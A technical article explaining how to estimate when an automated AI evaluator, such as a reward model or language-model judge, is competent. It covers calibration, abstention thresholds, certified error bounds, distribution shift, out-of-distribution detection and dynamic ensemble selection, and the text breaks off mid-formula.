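# Estimating where an automated evaluator is competent before trusting its verdict

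## What it means for an evaluator to be competent on one input

An automated evaluator is an AI model that scores or compares the outputs of other AI systems in place of a person. Developers use evaluators to supply the reward signal when training a language model, pick the best of several candidate answers, filter training data and rank finished systems. People can read only a small part of this output, so most verdicts go unchecked. Estimating an evaluator's competence means estimating how likely a particular verdict is to be correct when the right answer is not known. The methods come from older machine learning work on measuring uncertainty, classifiers that may decline to answer, and dynamic ensemble selection, in which a system chooses for each input which models in a pool to trust.

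### Reward models and language-model judges

A reward model is a model that developers train on preference data to give an output a numerical score. The data consist of prompts, each with two responses and a record of which one a person (or sometimes another model) preferred. The standard way to turn scores into preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses a and b to the same prompt,

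P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the score, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. As Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, adding to r any amount that depends only on the prompt therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. So a score of 7 on one prompt and 4 on another does not show that the first answer is better, let alone that the evaluator is more competent on the first prompt. Some developers avoid this problem with a pairwise reward model, which takes both responses as input together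 and outputs a single preference.

A language-model judge is a general language model prompted for a verdict, usually with a list of criteria. It writes its verdict as text, often after a stretch of reasoning, so it is slower and more expensive than a reward model, but it can be far more accurate. The hard subset of RM-Bench tests whether an evaluator notices small differences in content despite differences in style. On that subset, Xu, Lu and colleagues report 46.6% accuracy for a leading reward model, slightly worse than a coin flip, and 78.9% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acting as judge.

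Developers now combine different kinds of evaluators in one training system. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on an open language model, describes one that uses rule-based checkers for logic and code, a reasoning model whose confidence in a response is converted into a Bradley–Terry win rate, and a judge that grades research reports against a rubric.

### What makes a verdict correct

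Competence is the probability that an evaluator's verdict is correct on inputs like the one at hand. *VERA* (Xu, Razak and colleagues, 2026) writes it as R(x) = P(Y* = ŷ(x) | X = x), where ŷ(x) is the verdict on input x and Y* is the reference verdict. The paper adds that R(x) can differ from the probability the evaluator assigns to its own verdict. The definition doesn't specify where the reference verdict comes from or which inputs count as alike.

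Sometimes the reference is a checkable answer. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) had one model answer hard questions in mathematics, coding, reasoning and general knowledge several times, then paired an answer that passed an automatic check with one that failed. An evaluator is competent on one of the 350 pairs if it picks the correct answer. The paper uses this standard because crowd workers with little time for a difficult problem may favour whichever answer is longer or merely looks plausible.

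When no program can check an answer, experts or careful raters may supply the correct one. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) took 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini and counted a verdict on factual accuracy as right when it matched a label from high-quality human raters. By this measure, an evaluator is competent when it agrees with those raters, even when they are wrong.

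Majority preference is an even looser standard. If 60% of people prefer response a, an evaluator that picks a matches the majority but disagrees with 40% of individuals. A person's preference may also depend on what they value. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu et al., 2026) describes a pair of home-workout plans on which 19 language-model judges split 8 to 11, although all 19 found the same plan more specific. Keeping each judge's assessments of such single attributes and refitting only the weight given to each attribute to match a dataset's own labels raised average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%. Part of what looks like incompetence is therefore a mismatch between the judge's standards and the dataset's.

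If x is the full text of one case with a fixed right answer, a fixed verdict on it is either right or wrong, so R(x) is 1 or 0. Any value in between comes from grouping the case with "inputs like the one at hand." Cases can be grouped by topic, by closeness in some feature space, or by score, as *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) does when it defines the probability that an answer passes a final verifier given its reward score. Different groupings can give different competences for the same verdict, and the verdict doesn't determine which grouping to use.

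A judge's verdict on the same input can vary between runs. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match a judge's 50-run verdict with 95% probability. More runs make the verdict more stable, but it can still be wrong because the judge can repeat the same mistake.

### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose an evaluator is right 95% of the time on nine tenths of its inputs and 45% of the time on the remaining tenth. Its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, which is slightly below its accuracy on most inputs and twice its accuracy on the rest. The difficult tenth also produces more than half of all errors (5.5 in every 100 verdicts, against 4.5 from the other nine tenths). If difficult inputs grow to half of the total, average accuracy falls to 70% even though the evaluator has not changed.

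Real evaluators are uneven in the same way. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), by Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, the top model averaged 84.1 across six domains, but scored 98.4 on spotting off-topic answers and 66.3 on checking precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". *SLMJury* (2026) found that the best small judges reached 92–97% on mathematics but 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

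Weak spots with a name, like "precise instructions", are easier to handle because an overseer can look them up. But an evaluator is often competent on only some of the inputs within a domain. The AI fact-checker that Jain and colleagues built was right on 87.7% of sentences overall, but on only 60.5% of the 280 where its confidence was lowest. That implies roughly 92% accuracy on the rest.

### Four questions that are easy to confuse

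An overseer judging a single verdict might ask whether the input is unfamiliar, whether the evaluator is confident, whether its confidence matches its accuracy on average, or whether this verdict is correct. Only the verdict's correctness matters in the end, but nobody can observe it without the reference answer. A competence estimate is a number that the overseer computes without that answer and that is meant to predict whether the verdict is correct.

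An evaluator can be wrong on a familiar input even when its confidence is high and reliable on average, and right on an unfamiliar input when its confidence is low and of unknown reliability. Suppose a reward model is trained on English homework help, and its verdicts at 95% confidence on held-out homework are right 95% of the time. It then compares two responses to a famous puzzle with one number changed. One response solves the changed puzzle, the other fluently repeats the well-known solution, and the model puts 95% on the second. This error is among the 5% expected at that confidence. The model next compares two responses to a simple sum in Welsh, a language in which nobody has measured how reliable its confidence is. It puts only 55% on the correct response, but its verdict is right.

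Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, treated detecting a model's errors and detecting inputs from outside its training distribution as two related problems. One simple statistic, the highest probability in the model's output, helped with both, which may be why people still confuse the two. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects that many methods meant to detect out-of-distribution inputs instead test whether the model's internal features look atypical or its prediction has low confidence, so they can miss an out-of-distribution input with typical features and a confident prediction.

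A judge can also state higher confidence on inputs where it is less accurate. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, gave a language-model judge descriptions of 500 three-sided dice with known biases and asked it to predict the results of 100 rolls. With no information about a die, the judge stated an average confidence of 90.9 out of 100, and its error was 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 2. When the description nearly revealed the bias, its stated confidence fell to 14.8 and its error to 0.007. This result comes from an artificial task and one judge with one style of prompt, but an overseer that relied on high confidence there would have trusted the less accurate predictions.

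Agreement among several judges is often used in place of one judge's confidence, and it has a similar weakness. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, warn that judges with overlapping training data may agree for the same wrong reason. The majority vote of their 17-judge panel was wrong on about 34% of comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between chatbot answers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), six frontier models judged RewardBench pairs with a mean accuracy of 89%, and their majority vote was only about one point better, at 90%.

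Calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy, is a property of a group of verdicts. The evaluator with the 95% and 45% regions would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "90%" to every verdict, but its confidence would not help distinguish good verdicts from bad ones. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, therefore measures calibration separately and sorts predictions by whether they were confident and whether they were true. The confident, false predictions are the harmful ones, because an overseer that relies on confidence has no reason to check them.

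### Ignorance, disagreement and what to do about each

An evaluator that assigns 50% to each of two responses may lack information, or it may have correctly predicted that people are evenly split. The first case is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data and which more data could reduce. The second is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from disagreement about the item itself and which more labels can't remove.

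Lail separates expert disagreement from epistemic uncertainty with an identity from information theory. The total uncertainty about the next expert's label equals the expected disagreement within the pool of experts plus the information that the label would give about the pool. For example, a 50–50 prediction carries one bit of uncertainty, which can come entirely from either source. If the evaluator is certain that the experts split evenly, the whole bit is disagreement, and another label would add no information about the pool. If it is certain that the experts are unanimous but has no idea which label they would give, the whole bit is epistemic, and one label would resolve it.

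An oversight system can accept the verdict, abstain (withhold the verdict because estimated competence is too low), or escalate (pass the input to a stronger evaluator or a person). Coverage is the share of inputs on which it accepts the verdict, and the selective error rate is the error rate among accepted verdicts. In the 95%/45% example, a perfect competence estimate would let the system accept nine tenths of the verdicts with a selective error rate of 5%. Real estimates are imperfect, and where to set the competence threshold for accepting a verdict, with or without a guaranteed error rate, is a separate question.

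Escalating an input to a stronger evaluator helps only if that evaluator is more accurate on the inputs it receives. In Jain and colleagues' test, human raters were less accurate than the AI fact-checker overall, but on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, they scored 71.3% and it scored 60.5%. Handing those sentences to the raters raised total accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Escalation also helps only when more knowledge could reduce the uncertainty, which is why Xu, Lu and colleagues use epistemic uncertainty alone to decide which of a reward model's pairs to send to a judge.

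Lail tested the same idea on 3,113 sentence pairs, each with labels from 100 annotators. Requesting expert labels for the tenth of pairs with the highest epistemic uncertainty removed 15.0 units of error, while choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2. The much cruder rule of picking the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3. Separating epistemic uncertainty from the total is therefore sound, but there is still little evidence from real data that doing so requires a model.

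### When the data change

Every competence estimate leans on past cases, so it matters how new ones differ from them. Distribution shift is any difference between the data on which someone trained or calibrated an evaluator and the data it now sees. Write x for the input and y for the correct verdict. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, distinguish three pure cases:

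- **Covariate shift:** the inputs P(x) change, while the relation P(y | x) stays the same.
- **Prior probability shift, or label shift:** the frequency of the labels P(y) changes, while the inputs that go with each label, P(x | y), stay the same.
- **Concept shift:** the relation P(y | x) itself changes, while the inputs P(x) stay the same.

Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the evaluator's competence on any given input does not. For example, difficult inputs might grow from a tenth of the total to half. Label shift can change the best verdict on the same text, because a borderline essay is probably acceptable if most essays are, and probably not if most are poor. This mainly affects evaluators that grade one output at a time, since random ordering keeps the labels "first" and "second" equally common in pairwise comparisons. Concept shift is the most dangerous for an overseer,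 because competence changes while the inputs look the same. Cao and colleagues found that longer responses tended to be preferred in one public dataset, Nectar, and rejected in another, PPE Best-of-K. An evaluator that learned from Nectar to reward length would keep doing so on PPE Best-of-K, where it would make its verdicts less accurate.

A change from human-made to AI-generated content can bring all three at once, whether or not evaluators favour AI text as such. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied 2.1 million scientific preprints posted up to June 2024 and used a statistical detector to find those written with AI help. The AI-assisted manuscripts had more complex prose, which is a shift in the inputs. More complex prose was associated with a better chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue among the other manuscripts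 but a worse chance among the AI-assisted ones, so the relation between a visible feature and the label reversed.

Publication is a rough proxy for quality and the detector makes mistakes, but reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. The shift in label frequency is more of an inference. If polished prose no longer takes much effort, weak papers can multiply faster than good ones, and Kusumegi and colleagues warn of this. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set aside cases in which the inputs and their relation to the labels change together, partly because such cases seemed rare and partly because they were "so hard that we currently consider them impossible to solve".

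## Theory: what can be known about a verdict without the right answer

### Chow's rule

If an overseer knew the competence R(x) on every input, whether to accept a verdict would depend only on the losses assigned to errors and abstentions. Let a wrong verdict have a loss of 1, a right one 0, and an abstention c. Accepting the verdict on x then has an expected loss of 1 − R(x), so the overseer minimizes expected loss by abstaining whenever 1 − R(x) is greater than c. Chow (1970) described this rule for pattern recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. If an undetected error does $20 of damage and a human check costs $1, then c = 1/20, and the overseer should abstain whenever a verdict has more than a 5% chance of being wrong.

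Chow also showed that the error rate follows from the rejection rate. Suppose the overseer tightens the threshold from a 10% chance of error to 9%, and the rule rejects 200 more verdicts. Each of these had a 9–10% chance of being wrong, so they contain about 19 errors. If the probabilities are correct, the overseer can add up such slices to work out how many errors remain at any threshold without seeing any right answers.

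In practice the probabilities are estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when these estimates contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. For example, a judge that is overconfident only when it passes an answer would need a stricter threshold for "acceptable" than for "unacceptable". But finding where a judge is overconfident requires labelled data.

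### The trade-off between coverage and error

Costs can be as hard to pin down as probabilities. Much later work therefore starts from a tolerable error rate and tries to accept as many verdicts as possible within it. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, set out the terms. Let g(x) be 1 if the system accepts the verdict on x and 0 if it abstains. Then

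coverage = E[g(X)], and selective error rate = P(verdict wrong and g(X) = 1) / E[g(X)].

How much accuracy the system gains by giving up coverage depends on how well its competence estimate ranks the inputs. For the 95%/45% evaluator from the previous section, a perfect ranking halves the error rate from 10% to 5% by rejecting a tenth of the inputs. With a random ranking, the error rate stays at 10% however much the system rejects. If the ranking is backwards, as it was for Lail's dice-predicting judge, abstaining raises the error rate. A system that rejected half of all inputs, all from the easy region, would have a selective error rate of 15%.

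El-Yaniv and Wiener also asked when a system can be certain of making no errors. They assumed that the labels contain no noise and that the right answers follow one rule from a known set. Their learner keeps every rule that fits all the labelled examples, and accepts an input only if the rules it kept agree on it. If "prefer the answer with correct arithmetic" and "prefer the longer answer" both fit the labelled pairs, the learner abstains whenever the longer answer contains the mistake. The true rule is always among those kept, so the learner is never wrong on an input it accepts.

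If a learner must make no errors on the inputs it accepts and the set of possible rules is finite, the upper bound on the share of inputs it rejects shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of labelled examples. If the set is infinite, the learner may have to reject every input. El-Yaniv and Wiener constructed a distribution of inputs on which this happens even for linear classifiers. Most practical methods therefore tolerate some errors and try to limit their rate.

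### Certifying an error rate

An overseer with some labelled examples can put an upper limit on the selective error rate without knowing R(x) and without assuming that the competence estimate is any good. The argument has four steps:

1. Choose a competence estimate and a threshold, and accept every verdict whose estimate reaches the threshold. Do this before looking at any labels.
2. Run the evaluator on a calibration set, a collection of inputs with known right answers that come independently from the same distribution as future inputs. Suppose the system accepts m verdicts, and k of them are wrong.
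3. Each accepted verdict has the same unknown probability r of being wrong, where r is the selective error rate. The number of errors therefore follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of seeing k or fewer is the sum, for j from 0 to k, of C(m, j) rʲ (1 − r)^(m − j), where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from m.
4. That probability falls as r rises. Find the value U at which it equals δ, say 5%.

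U is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound (1934). If the true rate r were above U, a count as low as k would have had a probability below δ. The bound therefore falls below the true rate in at most a fraction δ of calibration sets. Statistical software computes U as the 1 − δ quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) point out in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* that this is the tightest possible bound in this setting, and that formulas such as Hoeffding's inequality only approximate it.

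The upper bound can be well above the observed error rate, especially in small samples. At 95% confidence, 5 errors in 100 accepted verdicts give a bound of about 10.2%, while 50 errors in 1,000 give about 6.3%. If there are no errors, the sum has only one term and the equation becomes (1 − U)^m = 0.05. Certifying an error rate of at most 5% then requires 0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m must be at least 59. With one error, m must be at least 93.

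These numbers count only accepted verdicts. If the system accepts a fifth of its inputs, it needs about 295 labelled examples to get 59 accepted ones. A good evaluator may also fail the test. One with a true selective error rate of 2%, well under the target, would make no errors in 59 accepted verdicts only about 30% of the time. Small calibration sets are still safe, because they make the system abstain unnecessarily but don't make it more likely to certify a bad threshold.

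The quality of the competence estimate affects coverage but not the validity of the bound. A useless estimate produces a correct certificate for a very small share of inputs, or no certificate at all. Several systems for language-model judges use such bounds for this reason.

### Searching for a threshold

Step 1 fixed the threshold in advance, but an overseer wants to try many thresholds and keep the one that accepts the most verdicts. The argument then fails, because each additional test is another chance to certify a bad threshold by luck. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives the probability of at least one false certification among N independent tests as 1 − (1 − δ)^N. For 20 thresholds at δ = 5%, that is 64%. Tests on the same data are far from independent, so the real probability is lower,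 but it can still be well above 5%.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the problem as testing many hypotheses at once. For each threshold, the hypothesis to reject is that the error rate exceeds the target. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each test runs at 0.25% instead of 5%, so rejecting the hypothesis with no observed errors takes 117 accepted verdicts instead of 59.

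Fixed-sequence testing often loses less statistical power than correcting for multiple tests. The overseer decides on an order in advance, usually from the strictest threshold to the most lenient, tests each one at the full 5% significance level, and stops at the first failure. No correction is needed because the procedure can certify a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold in the sequence passes its test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. However, if the sequence starts with a threshold so strict that it accepts only 40 calibration items, that threshold can't pass at a 5% target error rate even with no errors, and the procedure stops with nothing certified.

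Geifman and El-Yaniv instead test fewer thresholds. Their algorithm finds a threshold by binary search, so with about 5,000 labelled images it makes only 13 tests and divides δ by 13. On the CIFAR-10 image dataset, it certified an error rate of 1% at 99.9% confidence while accepting 78% of images. The error rate on new images was 0.92%.

The correction can also remove nearly all of the coverage. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, tuned two thresholds together on about 1,000 calibration items, which allows up to a million threshold pairs. At a target error rate of 20%, a Bonferroni correction reduced coverage from 100% to 93% on one set of trivia questions, but from 82% to 5% on a harder set. The paper's main results omit the correction, and average error rates still stayed below the target. Neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same verdicts, so Bonferroni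 is certainly too cautious here. However, an average below the target over 100 random splits is weaker evidence than it looks, because the guarantee concerns how often a calibration set leads to thresholds whose error rate exceeds the target.

### An average over accepted inputs

The certificate covers accepted verdicts as a group. If an overseer accepts every verdict from the 95%/45% evaluator, a certificate of "at most 11% errors" can be valid even though most verdicts in the difficult tenth are wrong. The certificate's 95% confidence refers to the random draw of the calibration set, not to the probability that any given verdict is right.

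The same gap appears in methods that correct a judge's overall score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula from medical testing. If a judge passes a share p of answers, and recognises correct answers with probability q₁ and incorrect ones with probability q₀, the true share of correct answers is (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1). With q₁ = 90%, q₀ = 70% and p = 60%, this gives 50%. Of every 60 answers the judge passes, 45 are then correct and 15 are not. The corrected total is right, but the overseer still can't tell which 15 of the passed answers are wrong.

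Without further assumptions, even a better method cannot give a guarantee for each input. Vladimir Vovk, and later Rina Foygel Barber and co-authors, proved limits of this kind for conformal prediction, a family of methods that output a set of possible answers with a guaranteed chance of containing the right one. The reasoning also applies to verdicts. A calibration set of 1,000 items has a 99% chance of containing nothing from any given region that makes up one in 100,000 inputs. The set would therefore almost always look the same if the evaluator were always wrong in that region and unchanged elsewhere.

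A method with a 95% guarantee for every input may accept verdicts in that region at most 5% of the time in the altered world. In the original world, it can therefore accept them at most about 6% of the time, however good the evaluator is there. The region could have been anywhere. So the method has to abstain almost everywhere. (The argument assumes that no exact input is common. If the same question comes up thousands of times, an overseer can simply measure the evaluator's accuracy on it.)

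Guarantees for groups lie in between. If an overseer names the groups in advance, such as mathematics or Welsh, each can have its own Clopper–Pearson bound. A 5% limit then requires at least 59 accepted verdicts per group, and more if all the bounds have to hold at once. Covering every possible group above some size is much harder. An overall error rate below 0.5% guarantees a rate below 5% in every possible tenth of the accepted inputs, even if all the errors fall in the same tenth. Certifying 0.5% takes 598 accepted verdicts without an error. Barber and co-authors found that, without assumptions about the distribution, essentially no method does better than this crude approach. Useful local estimates therefore have to assume something about how competence varies, typically that it is similar on similar inputs.

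### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

The derivation above assumed that calibration items and new inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution. Conformal prediction needs only the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration and new data together would not change their joint distribution.

Suppose each of 99 calibration items has a score for how badly its right answer fits the evaluator's output. If a new item is exchangeable with them, its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 10% chance of being among the ten worst. A method that keeps every answer outside the ten worst will therefore keep the right one 90% of the time. If there are two possible answers and the method keeps both, it has in effect abstained. If new inputs are harder than the calibration items, right answers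 fall among the ten worst more often, and the 90% rate no longer holds.

Badshah and colleagues note that any change to the task, the judge or the model under evaluation violates exchangeability and calls for recalibration. Developers make such changes often, so exchangeability is easy to lose.

Reweighting the calibration data can correct for covariate shift, where only the mix of inputs changes. Let p(x) be the density of inputs in the calibration data and q(x) their density now. Each calibration item gets the weight w(x) = q(x) / p(x), so inputs that have become more common count for more. Suppose the difficult inputs of the 95%/45% evaluator grow from a tenth of the total to half. A calibration set of 1,000 contains 900 easy items with 45 errors and 100 difficult ones with 55. The easy items get a weight of 5/9 and the difficult ones a weight of 5, so the weighted errors are 25 + 275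 = 300 out of 1,000, which matches the true new error rate of 30%. The overseer needs no new labels for this estimate, but it is less precise, because 1,000 items with such unequal weights carry about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani, Barber and co-authors proved in 2019 that conformal prediction with these weights recovers its guarantee under covariate shift if the ratio is known. *CS-WCP* (Shihab and Afrin, 2026) covers the case where the ratio is unknown and an overseer has to estimate the proportions of different kinds of traffic to a judge. It subtracts three terms from the guarantee of 1 − α, one for the uncertainty of those estimates, one for differences within each kind of traffic, and one, κ, for any change in the relation between input and correct label. For a verdict that is either right or wrong, κ is the average change in competence on the same input.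 If competence shifts by 15 percentage points on average, a 90% guarantee can fall to 75% even with perfect weights.

Collecting more unlabelled inputs reduces the uncertainty about the proportions but doesn't put an upper limit on κ. Shihab and Afrin add a check on a small labelled sample from the new distribution, which can show that the assumptions have failed but can't confirm that they hold. Weighting also requires some overlap between the calibration set and the new distribution, so if the calibration set contains no Welsh, reweighting can't make it informative about Welsh.

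Label shift can also be corrected by assuming that one relation stays fixed. The formula that Lee and colleagues use doesn't depend on how common correct answers were in the calibration data, so it remains valid when that share changes, as long as the judge's two accuracy rates, q₁ and q₀, stay the same. An overseer with only unlabelled data has to assume that these rates haven't changed.

### The two-worlds argument

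A short proof by Shihab and Afrin compares two worlds with the same labelled calibration data and the same unlabelled new inputs. The evaluator is right on every new input in one world and wrong on every new input in the other. Its scores, stated confidence, internal features and agreement with other judges are identical in both worlds, because none of them depends on the right answer. Any competence estimate that an overseer computes from these quantities must therefore be the same in both.

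When there are two possible answers, the proof gives a minimum average size for the prediction sets. A valid method must include 0 with probability at least 1 − α, in case the answer is always 0, and must include 1 with at least the same probability, in case the answer is always 1. Adding these probabilities gives an average set size of at least 2(1 − α), which is 1.8 out of 2 for a 90% guarantee. The method can therefore narrow the set to one answer on at most 20% of inputs. A method that ignored the input could do just as well by keeping both answers 80% of the time and otherwise picking one by tossing a coin.

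It is reasonable to think the unreliable world far-fetched, since an evaluator that was right on 90% of yesterday's inputs is very unlikely to be wrong on all of today's. But the reason for thinking so comes from experience of how evaluators and tasks tend to change, not from the new data. Milder versions of the unreliable world are quite realistic. For instance, the length-rewarding evaluator from the previous section could look equally confident on both of Cao and colleagues' datasets, although rewarding length would mislead it on one of them.

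Every method of estimating competence rests on an assumption. Measuring accuracy on labelled neighbours assumes that competence is similar on similar inputs. Counting disagreements in a panel assumes that its members don't all make the same mistakes. Using an evaluator's confidence assumes that confidence is still related to accuracy as it was in the past. An overseer can test these assumptions where labels exist, but no amount of unlabelled data will establish them for a new domain.

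A small number of labels from the new domain is enough to bound the error rate there. If an overseer checks 59 accepted verdicts chosen at random from the new inputs and finds no errors, then at 95% confidence the selective error rate in the new domain is at most 5%, regardless of how the evaluator performed in the old one.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If unlabelled data can't show whether a verdict is right, they might still show that an input is unlike the training data, so that the system can abstain. This more modest goal is called out-of-distribution detection. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) examined when it is possible in principle. Their learner is trained only on familiar examples, then tested on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar ones in unknown proportions. Detection counts as learnable if, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar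 distributions under consideration, the learner's error approaches the lowest its class of models can achieve as the training data grow.

No useful class of models can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs if every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources is allowed, because the two sources in a pair can overlap. When an input could come from either source, accepting it causes errors on unfamiliar inputs and rejecting it causes errors on familiar ones. The best compromise depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are and what they look like, and the learner has no information about either.

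Fang and colleagues proved that detection can remain unlearnable even when no input could come from both sources. In that setting, detection is learnable with standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Texts of limited length meet this condition, but the theorem concerns what happens as training data grow without limit, and there are so many possible texts that it gives little reassurance in practice. A follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), extended the impossibility results to detectors that only rank inputs from more to less familiar, so choosing a better threshold does not avoid them.

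The positive results all add assumptions. Fang and colleagues found that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from the training images in both content and style, and they concluded that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) allowed the amount of training data to depend on the distribution and put no restriction on the detector. Even then, a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar data didn't guarantee that detection was learnable, which disproved a conjecture of Fang and colleagues.

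If there is a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, so that every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance τ from every familiar one, a learner can succeed by accepting an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. This rule follows the same logic as El-Yaniv and Wiener's zero-error strategy, since it accepts an input only when the input is familiar under every possibility consistent with the data. Smooth probability densities can replace the gap, provided the two sources still don't overlap.

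These conditions are plausible for photographs of objects from new categories, but much less so for fluent AI-generated text graded alongside human writing, where a given sentence could easily have come from either.

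## How dynamic ensemble selection estimates competence from labelled neighbours

If an evaluator is similarly competent on similar inputs, an overseer can estimate its competence on a new input by checking how the evaluator did on labelled examples close to that input. Dynamic ensemble selection does this for each model in a pool and uses the results to choose which models to trust. Most of the research concerns classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes, but the same methods work for automated evaluators if the classes are verdicts such as "pass" and "fail".

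### The three steps

Cruz, Souza and colleagues (2018), in *On dynamic ensemble selection and data preprocessing for multi-class imbalance learning*, divide the procedure into three steps:

1. Find the K items nearest to the new input in the selection set, a collection of labelled examples. These neighbours form the region of competence.
2. Estimate the competence of each member of the pool from its verdicts on the neighbours.
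3. Select the member with the highest estimate, or several members with high estimates, and use their verdict on the new input.

Selecting several members lowers the risk of relying on a single unsuitable one. The overseer can run every member on the selection set once and store the results, so the second step takes little computation when a new input arrives.

Dynamic ensemble selection uses the neighbours' labels to choose which classifiers to trust, and those classifiers then give the verdict. *Dynamic Ensemble Selection VS K-NN* (Cruz, Zakane and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how this differs from copying the neighbours' majority label, using an input near the border between two classes. Most of the input's seven neighbours belong to the other class, so the majority label would be wrong. One classifier in the pool is right on all seven neighbours, and it is right on the input too.

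### Rules that select one member

Two of the simplest rules come from research on detecting abnormal tissue in breast X-rays. Woods (1995), in *Computer-aided Diagnosis and Automated Screening of Digital Mammograms*, defined both, and Woods, Kegelmeyer and Bowyer (1997), in *Combination of multiple classifiers using local accuracy estimates*, tested the approach on five datasets. The first rule selects the member with the highest overall local accuracy:

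overall local accuracy = (neighbours on which the member is right) / K.

The second takes account of the member's verdict on the new input. If a judge passes the new answer, only the neighbours that it also passed count:

local class accuracy = (neighbours that the member gave this verdict and was right about) / (neighbours that the member gave this verdict).

Under local class accuracy, a judge that is usually right when it fails an answer but often wrong when it passes one gets a different estimate for each verdict. Cruz, Souza and colleagues give a later version that divides instead by the number of neighbours whose correct label is the verdict in question. For a pass verdict, this measures the share of good answers that the judge passes, so a judge that passes everything scores 100%. Anyone using published code should check which version it contains.

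Woods computed local accuracy only when the classifiers disagreed, since otherwise the choice between them makes no difference. If classifiers with conflicting verdicts tied for the highest estimate, the system used the most common verdict among them. Each classifier could have its own features and therefore its own neighbours. An older rule, classifier rank, counts how many neighbours a classifier gets right before its first mistake, starting with the nearest and moving outward.

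Multiple classifier behaviour estimates competence from past cases that produced the same pattern of verdicts. If judges A and B pass a new answer and C fails it, the rule finds labelled answers with the same verdicts and checks which judge was right about them. Giacinto, Roli and Fumera (2000), in *Selection of Classifiers Based on Multiple Classifier Behaviour*, searched all the training data for such cases and accepted slightly different patterns if there was no exact match. Their algorithm discards any classifier whose accuracy on these cases is below a rejection threshold. It selects the best remaining classifier if its lead over every other exceeds a second threshold. Otherwise, it picks at random among the classifiers close to the best, or combines them. In the later version that Cruz, Souza and colleagues describe, the system finds the K nearest neighbours, then keeps only those with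 a similar pattern of verdicts.

### Rules that select several members

In *Static and Dynamic Selection of Ensemble of Classifiers*, Ko (2007) built a family of rules called KNORA, for "K-nearest oracles". The oracles of a labelled item are the pool members that classify it correctly. KNORA-Eliminate keeps only members that are right on all K neighbours and takes a majority vote among them. If no member qualifies, it drops the farthest neighbour and tries again. KNORA-Union keeps every member that is right on at least one neighbour and gives it one vote for each neighbour it gets right.

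DES-P keeps every member whose local accuracy is higher than that of random guessing. With L possible verdicts, the estimate is

competence = local accuracy − 1/L,

and a member needs a result above zero. DES-KNN also considers whether members make the same mistakes. It first selects the N members with the highest local accuracy, then keeps the J of them that are least often wrong together. This matters for language-model judges, which can share mistakes.

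All these rules count a verdict as right or wrong, so a judge that put 51% on the correct verdict gets the same credit as one that put 99% on it. Woloszynski and Kurzynski's randomized reference classifier (2011) takes this difference into account. According to a MathWorks page for code that computes the measure, it replaces the classifier's support for each class with a random number between 0 and 1, drawn from a beta distribution whose mean equals the original support. Competence on a labelled item is the probability that the correct class receives the highest number, and therefore that the randomized classifier is correct. Trajdos and Kurzynski (2021) developed a new version of the random model in *Building an Ensemble of Classifiers via Randomized Models of Ensemble Members*.

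To estimate competence on a new input x, the method uses the whole selection set instead of K neighbours and gives nearby items more weight. If C(xₖ) is the competence on labelled item xₖ and d is its distance from x, then

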